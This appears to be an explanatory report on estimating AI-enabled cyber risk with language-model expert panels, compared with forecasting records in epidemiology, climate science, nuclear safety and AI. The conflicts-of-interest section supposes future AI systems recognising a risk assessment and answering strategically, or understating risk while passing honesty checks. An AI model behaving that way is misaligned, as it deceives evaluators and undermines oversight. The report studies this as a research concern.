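Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy on published scores from three hacking benchmarks, where the answers were known. On Cybench, they hid the score of each of 20 AI systems in turn, showed the personas the other 19 scores with a description of each system, and asked for the missing one. Across the three benchmarks, the predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores would have given errors of 12 to 20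 points.

On BountyBench, the correlation somewhat overstates the panel's skill, because AI systems are far better at fixing flaws than at finding them and the panel could see this from the other scores. Within a single type of task, the correlation was only 0.71.

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names and descriptions of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing near the average can easily produce a negative correlation here. Hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so these guesses will be slightly too low for the best systems and slightly too high for the worst. Restoring the systems' names brought back most of the accuracy. The models had been relying on information they already had about the systems, such as that one was weaker than another.

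The language models hadn't simply memorised the scores, since their errors were 13 to 19 points when Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench scores without showing them any others. But some of the descriptions contained hints. One mentioned an emphasis on "exploit development", and the system it described had the highest exploitation score of the ten on BountyBench.

The personas' ranges did less well than their best guesses, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This isn't a formal calibration test, because the personas gave a plausible range without a confidence level. Human experts' 90% ranges also often contain the truth only about half the time. Still, an analyst who entered the models' ranges into a simulation as 90% ranges would make the result look too certain.

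On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel could see. Experts are in the same position when they make estimates about future AI for a risk model. The benchmark test also used a single round of estimates, so it can't show whether the discussion makes them more accurate.

### Comparing the models with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat three human elicitations. In SaferAI's pilot study of malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed on average by 5 percentage points from those of Group A, the human group with the higher estimates. The two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 points. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group.

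On the ransomware model, both language models were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. These are the final medians for the most capable AI system in the questions:

| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Total attempts (product) | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

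Replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude Opus 4.1 would multiply the estimated number of attacks by 19. The two models' explanations don't account for the difference, because both include the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. An analyst can't correct for it with a fixed factor either, because Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher counts than the human panel, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give lower ones in SaferAI's version.

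The third study was an elicitation about melting ice sheets. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the models' estimates tracked the human experts' over short horizons, but this overstates the agreement. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about half the human experts' median.

### Why five personas are not five experts

On the ransomware questions, estimates from two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while estimates from the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. A persona changes the perspective from which the model answers, but the model's knowledge and its assumptions about what solving a hacking exercise implies for crime still come from the same training. When Lorenz and Fritz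 replaced the five security specialist personas with five identical "superforecasters" in the pilot study, the estimates changed by only two or three points.

Adding more personas won't fix this. Suppose the errors of any two personas have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure). The average of five personas is then as accurate as the average of 1.2 independent experts, and a thousand personas would only raise that to 1.25. Adding models from other developers would help more, although they have probably learned from much of the same text. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, also ranks comparing different models above comparing different prompts as a research priority.

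The close agreement after the mediator's summary shouldn't be taken as a sign of certainty either. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between models.

### How the models exposed an ambiguous question

In the ransomware worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The question was what the average ransom across all successful attacks would be if the gangs had AI. The human experts started from $550,000. On each model, four of the five personas started from 30% of that amount, $165,000, because victims who refuse to pay add nothing to the total. Their estimates therefore seemed to show AI making ransoms smaller when compared with the $550,000 baseline.

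Lorenz and Fritz traced the problem by reading the models' written reasons and their reasoning traces, the text a model produces before it answers. They then reran the question, asking only about victims who pay. For the least capable AI system, every persona's first estimate was now within 6% of $550,000. Asking human experts the revised question would have meant reconvening the panel.

The written reasons alone would not have been enough, because those from Claude Opus 4.1 never mentioned the multiplication by 30%. The discussion round also made that panel's answers less consistent with the intended question. One Claude persona had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After seeing the panel's average of $254,000, it cut its answer to $275,000 on the grounds that it was an outlier. The same persona on GPT-5.1 kept its answer and explained that the others were probably mixing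 the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

The same misreading might explain part of the gap that SaferAI found, since $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000. The match could be a coincidence, because SaferAI used a different model and different instructions. Rerunning its simulated panel with the clearer question would be a cheap way to check.

The humans may not have read the original question better. An average over all successful attacks must include those in which nobody pays. Unless the risk model applies the 30% elsewhere, the human answers would make its ransom estimate more than three times too high. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity only because the panels disagreed, so they could have missed one that everyone resolved in the same wrong way.

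### What the tests leave open

Predicting a benchmark score is much easier than estimating harm. A panel predicting one Cybench score can look at 19 others, but no analyst can give it comparable success rates for ransomware gangs using AI. Lorenz and Fritz accept that their tests offer only partial validation. Good predictions still show that a model can use the evidence it is given, which is a reason to keep testing the method.

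Agreement with human experts is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the pilot study, everyone started from a baseline of 25%, and the panels' averages for the easiest task ran from about 27% to 34%. A language model could therefore have agreed with the experts just by adding a few points to the baseline. The panels differed more for highly capable AI, where the baseline was less useful as a guide. Language models also learn from what security experts write, so they may make the same mistakes.

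Lorenz and Fritz also tested whether the estimates respond to new evidence. They do, but they can change by the wrong amount. When a few years of newer ice-sheet measurements were added to the briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%, even though the measurements were consistent with the earlier trend.

Later work has not settled the matter. Jackson and colleagues describe a SaferAI validation report in which simulated estimates were coherent and went in plausible directions, but they think the estimates' accuracy still has to be shown. They also cite Selby and colleagues, who found that different language models gave inconsistent estimates and favoured well-documented contexts. This is a particular concern for new kinds of attack. Much of the evidence also comes from an overlapping group of researchers. Fritz co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, and three of SaferAI's authors helped write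 the workshop report.

A better test would be to have human experts and several language models predict the results of uplift trials in advance. Organisers would have to repeat the comparison as developers replaced their models, because a good record for GPT-5.1 doesn't automatically apply to its successor.

### Conflicts of interest

A company that used its own model to decide whether that model was safe to release would have a conflict of interest, and could train the model, perhaps unintentionally, to give reassuring answers. In SaferAI's set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score helped define "current" AI in the risk models, and the same model estimated how much damage criminals could do with AI at that level. The questions described the AI by the tasks it could solve, which reduced the scope for bias in the model's own favour.

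The results don't suggest a simple bias in Anthropic's favour, since Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, predicted far more attacks than the humans did. Jackson and colleagues worry more about future systems, which may recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and answer strategically.

An analyst could test a language model for favouritism by changing the developer's name in a question and asking it again in a fresh session. This is harder with human experts, who remember the first version. But this check would not detect a model that understated the risk of all AI systems. Seed questions might not detect it either, because a model could answer them honestly and distort only the estimates that affect the decision.

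Human experts can also have conflicts of interest, as in Anthropic's survey of its own staff. But Jackson and colleagues point out that policymakers may trust a human panel more than a language model, even when the two are equally accurate.

For now, language models seem most useful for preparing a human elicitation. An analyst can run draft questions through several models for about $100, check the models' reasoning for misunderstandings, and see which inputs their estimates disagree on. Human experts can then concentrate on those inputs. In the ransomware model, the two counts in the table make up only 10 of the 50 estimates. The experts should also estimate a random selection of the inputs where the language models' estimates agree, in case the models all made the same mistake.

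## Which approach has been more accurate in other fields?

Few estimates of AI risk can be checked against what happened. In medicine, epidemiology, climate science and nuclear engineering, people have used both expert judgement and formal models for decades, so some of their predictions can be checked.

### Clinicians against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the longest-running comparison with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals and a statistical formula had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner on parole would reoffend. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them.

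*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) compared the accuracy of clinicians and formulas across 136 studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33–47% of the studies and clinicians in 6–16%, with the rest close to a tie. Formulas remained more accurate even when the clinicians were experienced, and clinicians did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person.

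Robyn Dawes's explanation, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), was that experts are good at choosing which variables matter but bad at combining them. In one study he described, judges at the University of Illinois predicted graduate students' grades from ten measures of each student. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Putting the ten measures on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. Even a formula fitted to the judges' own predictions reached 0.50, because it applied their reasoning more consistently than they did.

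This supports leaving the multiplication to a computer, as SaferAI does. But the Illinois formula combined measured facts such as test scores, while SaferAI's models mostly combine experts' guesses, and combining guesses consistently won't make them accurate.

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does most weeks, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula. Meehl warned that clinicians tend to see such exceptions too often, but in a fast-changing field they may be common.

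### Crowds and models in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, research groups sent weekly forecasts to shared hubs before anyone knew the outcome, so nobody could adjust a model to fit it. The hubs combined the models' forecasts into an ensemble, usually by taking their median or mean. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott et al., 2022) compares such an ensemble with a crowd of 32 researchers and volunteers over 21 weeks from October 2020. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott et al., 2024) reports a follow-up, a 13-week tournament for 90 people in the summer of 2021.

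Both studies used a score that penalises forecasts for missing the truth and for giving wide ranges. The table divides the crowd's score by the ensemble's for forecasts two weeks ahead, so the crowd did better where the figure is below 1:

| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| UK, scored on the counts | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| UK, scored on their logarithms | 0.91 | 0.97 |

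In Germany and Poland, the crowd predicted cases more accurately than the models did, but deaths less accurately. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people can foresee trends that are hard to model but have little intuition for the exact relationship between cases and deaths. Deaths follow cases after a delay, so a model can calculate many of the next fortnight's deaths from infections already reported. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, ran a similar comparison in the US with users of two forecasting websites. By Bosse and colleagues' account, the crowd there roughly matched the models on cases and did worse on deaths. That study had only six forecasts each for cases and deaths, all made while the epidemic was shrinking.

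The UK results don't fit the pattern, possibly because vaccination was changing the share of cases that ended in death. They also show how much the ranking of forecasts can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose one forecast is 200,000 cases when the truth is 100,000, and another is 20,000 when the truth is 10,000. The first error is ten times as large when scored on counts, but the two are equal on a logarithmic scale. The ensemble's forecasts tended to be lower than the crowd's, which worsened its score only a little when cases fell after the July peak but a lot, on the logarithmic scale, while cases were rising. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful to a hospital manager who mainly fears missing the start of a wave.

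These comparisons did not fully separate human judgment from models, because participants could look at any model they liked and the UK ensemble included the crowd's own forecasts as one of its roughly nine members. The crowds were also small. In the first study, a typical forecast came from six people, and the only two who took part every week were authors on the paper.

### When the trend turned

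Covid-19 cases in Germany peaked in November 2020, and every method missed the peak. The worst was a simple model that assumed each infected person would keep infecting as many others as before, so it projected exponential growth past the peak. Once cases had turned, the crowd adjusted fastest and the ensemble slowest. Bosse and colleagues think the forecasters may have known about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing rules that followed. If so, this resembles Meehl's broken-leg example, in which people know a relevant fact that the model lacks, although the crowd only made proper use of that knowledge after the peak. In the UK the following July, people and models all overshot the peak again.

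*Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* found that models of the American epidemic had the same trouble at the beginning and peak of waves. But Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022), in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, found that two models that simulate individual people predicted a downturn in Poland. Turns in deaths were easier to predict because cases usually turn first, and the ensemble predicted the December 2020 peak in Polish deaths quite well.

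The crowd's ranges were much worse than its best guesses. In Germany and Poland, its 90% ranges for cases contained the actual number only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. The simple exponential model had larger errors but better calibrated ranges, because its uncertainty grew quickly with time. The crowd was therefore the better source for the most likely number of cases, but its ranges were not a reliable guide to how bad things could get.

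### Ebola experts and the upper tail

Most of the people in those crowds were not responsible for fighting the epidemic. For *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Many of them were in the affected area or had just left it. Each month from November 2019 to March 2020, the specialists gave probabilities that cases in particular districts would reach 2, 6, 10 or 20. Two statistical models estimated the same probabilities.

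Overall, the experts' average forecast and the models were about equally accurate, and no single expert was consistently better than the others. But 12 of the 15 experts overestimated the probability that a district would have at least two cases and underestimated the probability that it would have at least 20. In January they gave Beni district no chance of exceeding 20 cases, and it had 22. The models showed no consistent bias in either direction.

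The experts did better on districts outside the main list. They could name any that worried them, and their combined forecast for those districts beat the models every month. They also correctly expected that March would be quiet, while both models did badly that month. Munday and colleagues note that their study covered only the end of the outbreak, when most districts had no cases, and that the models sometimes had two weeks' more data than the experts. The bias at 20 cases is based on only a handful of events because there were so few large local outbreaks.

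### Did combining people and models help?

Adding Bosse and colleagues' crowd forecast and exponential model to the German and Polish ensemble improved its score for COVID-19 cases two weeks ahead by 10%. For deaths, the same additions made the score 1% worse at two weeks and 5% worse at four. A different model, which calculated deaths from earlier cases, would have improved the ensemble's death forecasts even though the model alone was less accurate than the ensemble, presumably because its errors went in a different direction from those of the other forecasts. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which compared 13 teams over ten weeks, found that the ensemble did well but was not clearly better than the single models.

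Participants in the UK tournament also used a closer combination, much like SaferAI's. They forecast the number of people each infected person would infect, and a model converted this into cases and deaths. For cases, this was about as accurate as the same people's direct forecasts. For deaths, it scored about twice as badly as the ensemble. Participants could preview the cases their answers implied but not the deaths, and they couldn't change the model's assumption about how many cases would be fatal. The difference may have other causes, but it supports showing experts the total their answers imply.

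Adding people's forecasts to those of formal models does not always help, even when those people have money at stake. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, treated prices on the betting site Polymarket as forecasts of US flu hospitalisations. Over 16 weekly markets, the bettors did worse than most of the individual models submitted to the US government's flu hub. On two of three scoring rules, the best mixture of the market and the hub's ensemble gave the market no weight. For measles, a standard statistical trend fitted to past case counts beat the market in every month tested. In the first flu market, bettors had put nearly 8% of the probability on outcomes that published data had already ruled out.

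These markets were tiny, with $15,000 to $25,000 of trading in an average week, and the study covers one platform over a short period. It also averages prices over each market's whole life, so early prices may make the bettors look less accurate. Still, the contrast with the COVID-19 crowds suggests that "human judgement" should not be treated as one thing. Most of the first COVID-19 crowd came from a centre for modelling infectious diseases.

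### Ice sheets and the processes that models leave out

Scientists who estimate how much the ice sheets will raise sea level by 2100 can't check their forecasts within weeks, as epidemiologists can. *Ice Sheet Contributions to Future Sea-Level Rise From Structured Expert Judgment* (Bamber et al., 2019) combined estimates from 22 specialists, weighted by their answers to Cooke's seed questions. With 5°C of warming, the median estimate for Greenland and Antarctica combined was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. With 2°C, the figures were 26 cm and 81 cm.

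Models that simulate the physics of the ice gave lower estimates. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the two ice sheets' central contributions under very high emissions at about 13 cm and 12 cm, which together are roughly half the experts' median. The difference at the high end is harder to measure because the IPCC's main ranges stop at about the 83rd percentile, but the experts clearly thought an extreme rise was more likely.

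A model can include only the processes that its makers know how to express in equations. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level, and some glaciologists fear that its edge could begin a self-reinforcing retreat, or that tall ice cliffs could collapse under their own weight. Models handled the first process poorly and mostly omitted the second, but the experts could allow for both. Bamber and colleagues also asked them how the ice sheets' losses were related, since linked losses widen the range of the total. This elicitation was partly a model too, because the experts estimated snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea for each ice sheet, and a computer added up the estimates.

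Observations haven't settled whether the experts or the models were more accurate. From 2007 to 2017, the ice sheets lost mass at close to the highest rates in the IPCC's earlier projections, which suggests that the models of the time projected too little loss. But satellite measurements put the loss in 2017–2020 at about 370 billion tonnes a year, enough to raise the sea by only 1 mm a year. The experts' median for 5°C of warming requires an average rise of 5 mm a year over the century, their 95th percentile 18 mm, and the IPCC's central figures 2.5 mm. All three therefore depend on an acceleration that hasn't happened yet. In 2024, Morlighem and colleagues simulated the Thwaites glacier in West Antarctica and found that runaway cliff collapse was unlikely this century. If that is correct, the experts' upper tail was probably too high, but this evidence also comes from a model, not from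 observations.

### What the nuclear record shows

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear accident. Regulators had relied on the argument that a plant's physical barriers would contain even the worst accident, but by 1966 experts had recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could break through them. The physicist Norman Rasmussen and his team traced how failures of pumps, valves and operators could combine to cause a core melt at each of two American reactors. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

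The report's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites, and critics attacked the confidence behind such claims. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The team had little failure data and had struggled to account for single causes, such as a fire, that disable several safety systems at once. The group couldn't say whether the estimate was too high or too low. But it supported the method and wanted regulators to use it more. In January 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable.

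Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe. WASH-1400 had not studied this plant's design, but it had found that accidents of this kind, involving small leaks, routine disturbances and human mistakes, contributed more to the risk.

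WASH-1400's estimate of one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years is harder to judge. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so about one accident would be expected. The usual count is three (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima). If the estimate were correct, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more. This suggests that the estimate was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, though WASH-1400 was not meant to cover Soviet designs, and engineers changed many plants after 1979. Counting damaged reactors instead of accidents gives five, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima. The observed rate is then about 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, higher than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later benchmark of 1 in 10,000. Including partial meltdowns at early and experimental reactors would raise it further.

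Nobody collected careful holistic estimates in 1975 to compare with the model, so the record can't show that experts would have done worse. The record does show that the model was much more useful for finding weak points than for judging how confident its makers should be.

### Which conditions hold for AI risks?

Formulas were more accurate in Meehl's field because clinicians and researchers had many similar cases and eventually learned the outcomes. Rae and Alexander argue that forecasters also need feedback on their accuracy to gain skill from experience, and that even then the benefit can be small. In one experiment they cite, insurance underwriters, who assess risks of death every day, judged them only marginally better than members of the public did.

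A model can work with fewer past cases if the mechanism is stable and well understood, as with the delay between infection and death. Rae and Alexander contrast predicting how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, where physics helps, with predicting how governments will respond, where it doesn't. When the environment changes, people can use news that no model includes, but the crowds forecasting epidemics mostly did so late and with ranges that were too narrow.

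AI risks differ a great deal on these conditions:

| | Repeated cases | Fast feedback | Stable mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and ransomware | Many | Within months, though victims under-report | No, because attackers and defenders adapt |
| Attacks on power grids | Few | Only from tests and minor incidents | For the equipment, but not for the attackers |
| Biological weapons | Almost none | Only for laboratory steps | For the biology, but not for anyone's intentions |
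| Loss of control | None on a catastrophic scale | Only from tests and smaller failures | No, because each new system may behave differently |

Forecasting fraud and ransomware is most like forecasting COVID-19 cases. Analysts can update the baseline from records every few months, then ask experts what has just changed, such as a police operation or a new AI tool that criminals have started using. Analysts will probably need to widen the experts' ranges.

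Power grids resemble nuclear plants in that engineers can test the equipment and study near misses, so a model could show which small failures combine into a blackout. Its estimate of the yearly probability of a blackout would be less reliable, partly because one AI tool could help many attackers at once, just as one tsunami disabled three reactors at Fukushima.

A model of the risk from biological weapons needs different methods for its different parts. Researchers can run a trial to measure whether AI helps volunteers with a laboratory task, and the biology will be the same next year. Predicting how many people will try to build a weapon is closer to Rae and Alexander's question about governments, and terrorism experts get almost no feedback on such predictions.

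None of the three conditions holds for a loss-of-control catastrophe. The ice-sheet study is the closest of the four comparisons because its experts also had to allow for processes missing from the models, but they at least had decades of ice measurements. An analyst could still copy WASH-1400's most successful step by looking for small failures that might combine into a large one. Developers can test for many of these now and would get results soon enough to correct both the experts' judgments and the model.

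## How accurate have experts and models been about AI?

Some published forecasts about AI are now old enough to check against what happened. Most concern capabilities, such as the best result on a benchmark by a certain date. A few concern the effects of using AI, such as how much faster programmers work. Hardly any concern harm, which is what a risk assessment has to estimate. A good record of forecasting benchmark results doesn't guarantee accuracy about the effects of use or about harm.

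### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

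| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But one good language model raises the scores on all of these tests, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

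The experts' success on AI may also have had little to do with their knowledge of it. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and AI happened to be the field where optimism was more accurate. The climate technology specialists, who were not the same people as the AI specialists, were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, and their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts' forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

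Forecasters had already made the same mistake about AI. In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional superforecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they badly underestimated progress, and forecasters did so again in his follow-up contest for 2023. Steinhardt scored the forecasters, the experts and himself in *AI forecasting two years in*, and concluded that experts' explicit forecasts deserve more trust than their informal statements. This mildly supports asking experts for numerical forecasts.

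### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict AI progress over the coming year. The 421 who answered were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
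|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a much better record than the tournament's, though the task was easier because the forecasts covered only a year. The largest error was on Cybench, the benchmark that SaferAI uses in its risk models. Epoch AI read the respondents' reasons and found that many had called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from the past trend in scores. Others had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

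The respondents' ranges were also better than the calibration studies would suggest. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the 80% ranges contained the true value. But these percentages are shares of the people who gave ranges, not of questions, and five questions are too few to establish calibration. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

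The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, economists, other experts and superforecasters. In late 2025, the institute asked the panel to predict the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast.

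GPT-5.2 got that score by solving five of just 15 problems. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. A model able to solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test and their results were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would solve that many. The question counts only the highest score, so a lucky result can raise the answer but an unlucky one doesn't lower it. The problems also change from quarter to quarter. The experts were clearly wrong about the question as written, since the final answer can't now be below 33%, but the result is weaker evidence that they misjudged models' programming ability.

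A second forecast from the panel looks too low for a different reason. The median prediction for the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but METR's chart already showed 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May. If horizons double every four months, the remaining 10% increase takes about two weeks. Extrapolating at that rate from Claude Opus 4.6, which had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February, would also have been too slow, since the best system would have reached 3 hours 6 minutes only in late July. METR has trouble measuring the longest horizons, so the year-end figure may be hard to establish.

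### Did experts beat simple extrapolation?

The institute compared the tournament's participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

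This comparison pools all 38 questions. Many of them concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on those. But a forecaster who assumed no change in AI benchmarks would have done very badly. The pooled result therefore can't show whether experts or trend extrapolation would be more accurate on AI questions alone.

*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* makes a rough comparison between one of the tournament's AI forecasts and the estimate of the same quantity that Epoch AI used in a model of AI timelines. Epoch put the yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs at 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters' answers implied 6% to 11% and the experts' 6% to 20%. Over five years, spending would grow by a factor of 4 to 26 at Epoch's rates, but only 1.7 at the top of the superforecasters' range. The superforecasters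 also put the most expensive training run of 2024 at $35 million, although GPT-4, released in March 2023, had probably cost about $60 million. Even a timelines model with good equations would have been far too slow if it had used this panel's spending forecasts.

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has defended its record on AI with its own analysis, which gave it a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Metaculus reported beating naive baselines, but the margin on these questions was modest. If 30% of a set of questions resolved "yes", answering 30% every time would score 0.21.

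Linear extrapolation did well at predicting when AI would forecast as accurately as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute measures this with ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions about future events. In late 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in AI systems' scores and projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026, the institute thought AI had probably caught up, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That was a few months earlier than projected but well within the interval.

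Whether AI has really caught up is disputed. Half of the ForecastBench score comes from questions taken from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten that price, after correcting for the number of tests. An AI system could therefore come close to the superforecasters on these questions by staying close to the price. The extrapolation still successfully forecast the institute's own measure, but that measure may give too much credit for copying the market price.

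### Trends that were too slow and a scenario that was too fast

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures the length of cyber tasks that AI systems can complete without help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described performance in some areas as doubling every eight months, which was also the institute's estimate for cyber tasks in November 2025. In February 2026, the institute revised its estimate for cyber tasks to 4.7 months. It then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which did substantially better than either trend implied.

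Over one year, tasks become 2.8 times as long with an eight-month doubling time and 5.9 times as long with a 4.7-month one. A risk model that used the November figure would have been off by a factor of two after a year even if the February figure had held. The institute does not offer its fit as a prediction, and it says it's unclear whether the two new models mark a faster trend. But a company that has to plan its safeguards will use such a figure as a prediction anyway.

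Peters had already measured a shorter doubling time of about five months in June 2025, using five public benchmarks and METR's method of fitting success rates to task length (*Extending cyber task horizons*, 2025). The firm Lyptus Research later found 5.7 months using data since 2024 and 9.8 months using data since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. As with METR's own series, the estimate depends heavily on the starting year.

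These studies agree much more closely on how fast time horizons are growing than on how long they are. Peters put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes in mid-2025. At his growth rate, it would have reached about 18 minutes eight months later, but Lyptus reported roughly three hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Much of the gap may come from differences in the tests, since Peters gave each model a single attempt, while Lyptus allowed a budget of two million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Extending one study's trend is therefore not a reliable way to predict another study's measurements.

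The best-known detailed forecast, by contrast, has overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. Among the tests of ability, software benchmarks were furthest behind. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

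The overall grade depends on how the predictions are weighted. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the team preferred to average by category to keep those seven from dominating. There was also some confusion about the forecast for METR's 80% time horizon. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the team's timelines model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the graph the team had originally shared, which contained an error.

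In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to 70–90%. They had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the rise may come from that change. The same people wrote and graded the scenario, although they published the individual predictions and results for others to check.

Grading the scenario's predictions for 2025 does little to test its most important part, the takeoff predicted for 2027. That takeoff depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, and this effect was still small in 2025. The scenario could be 75% right about the pace of the early years and completely wrong, in either direction, about what follows.

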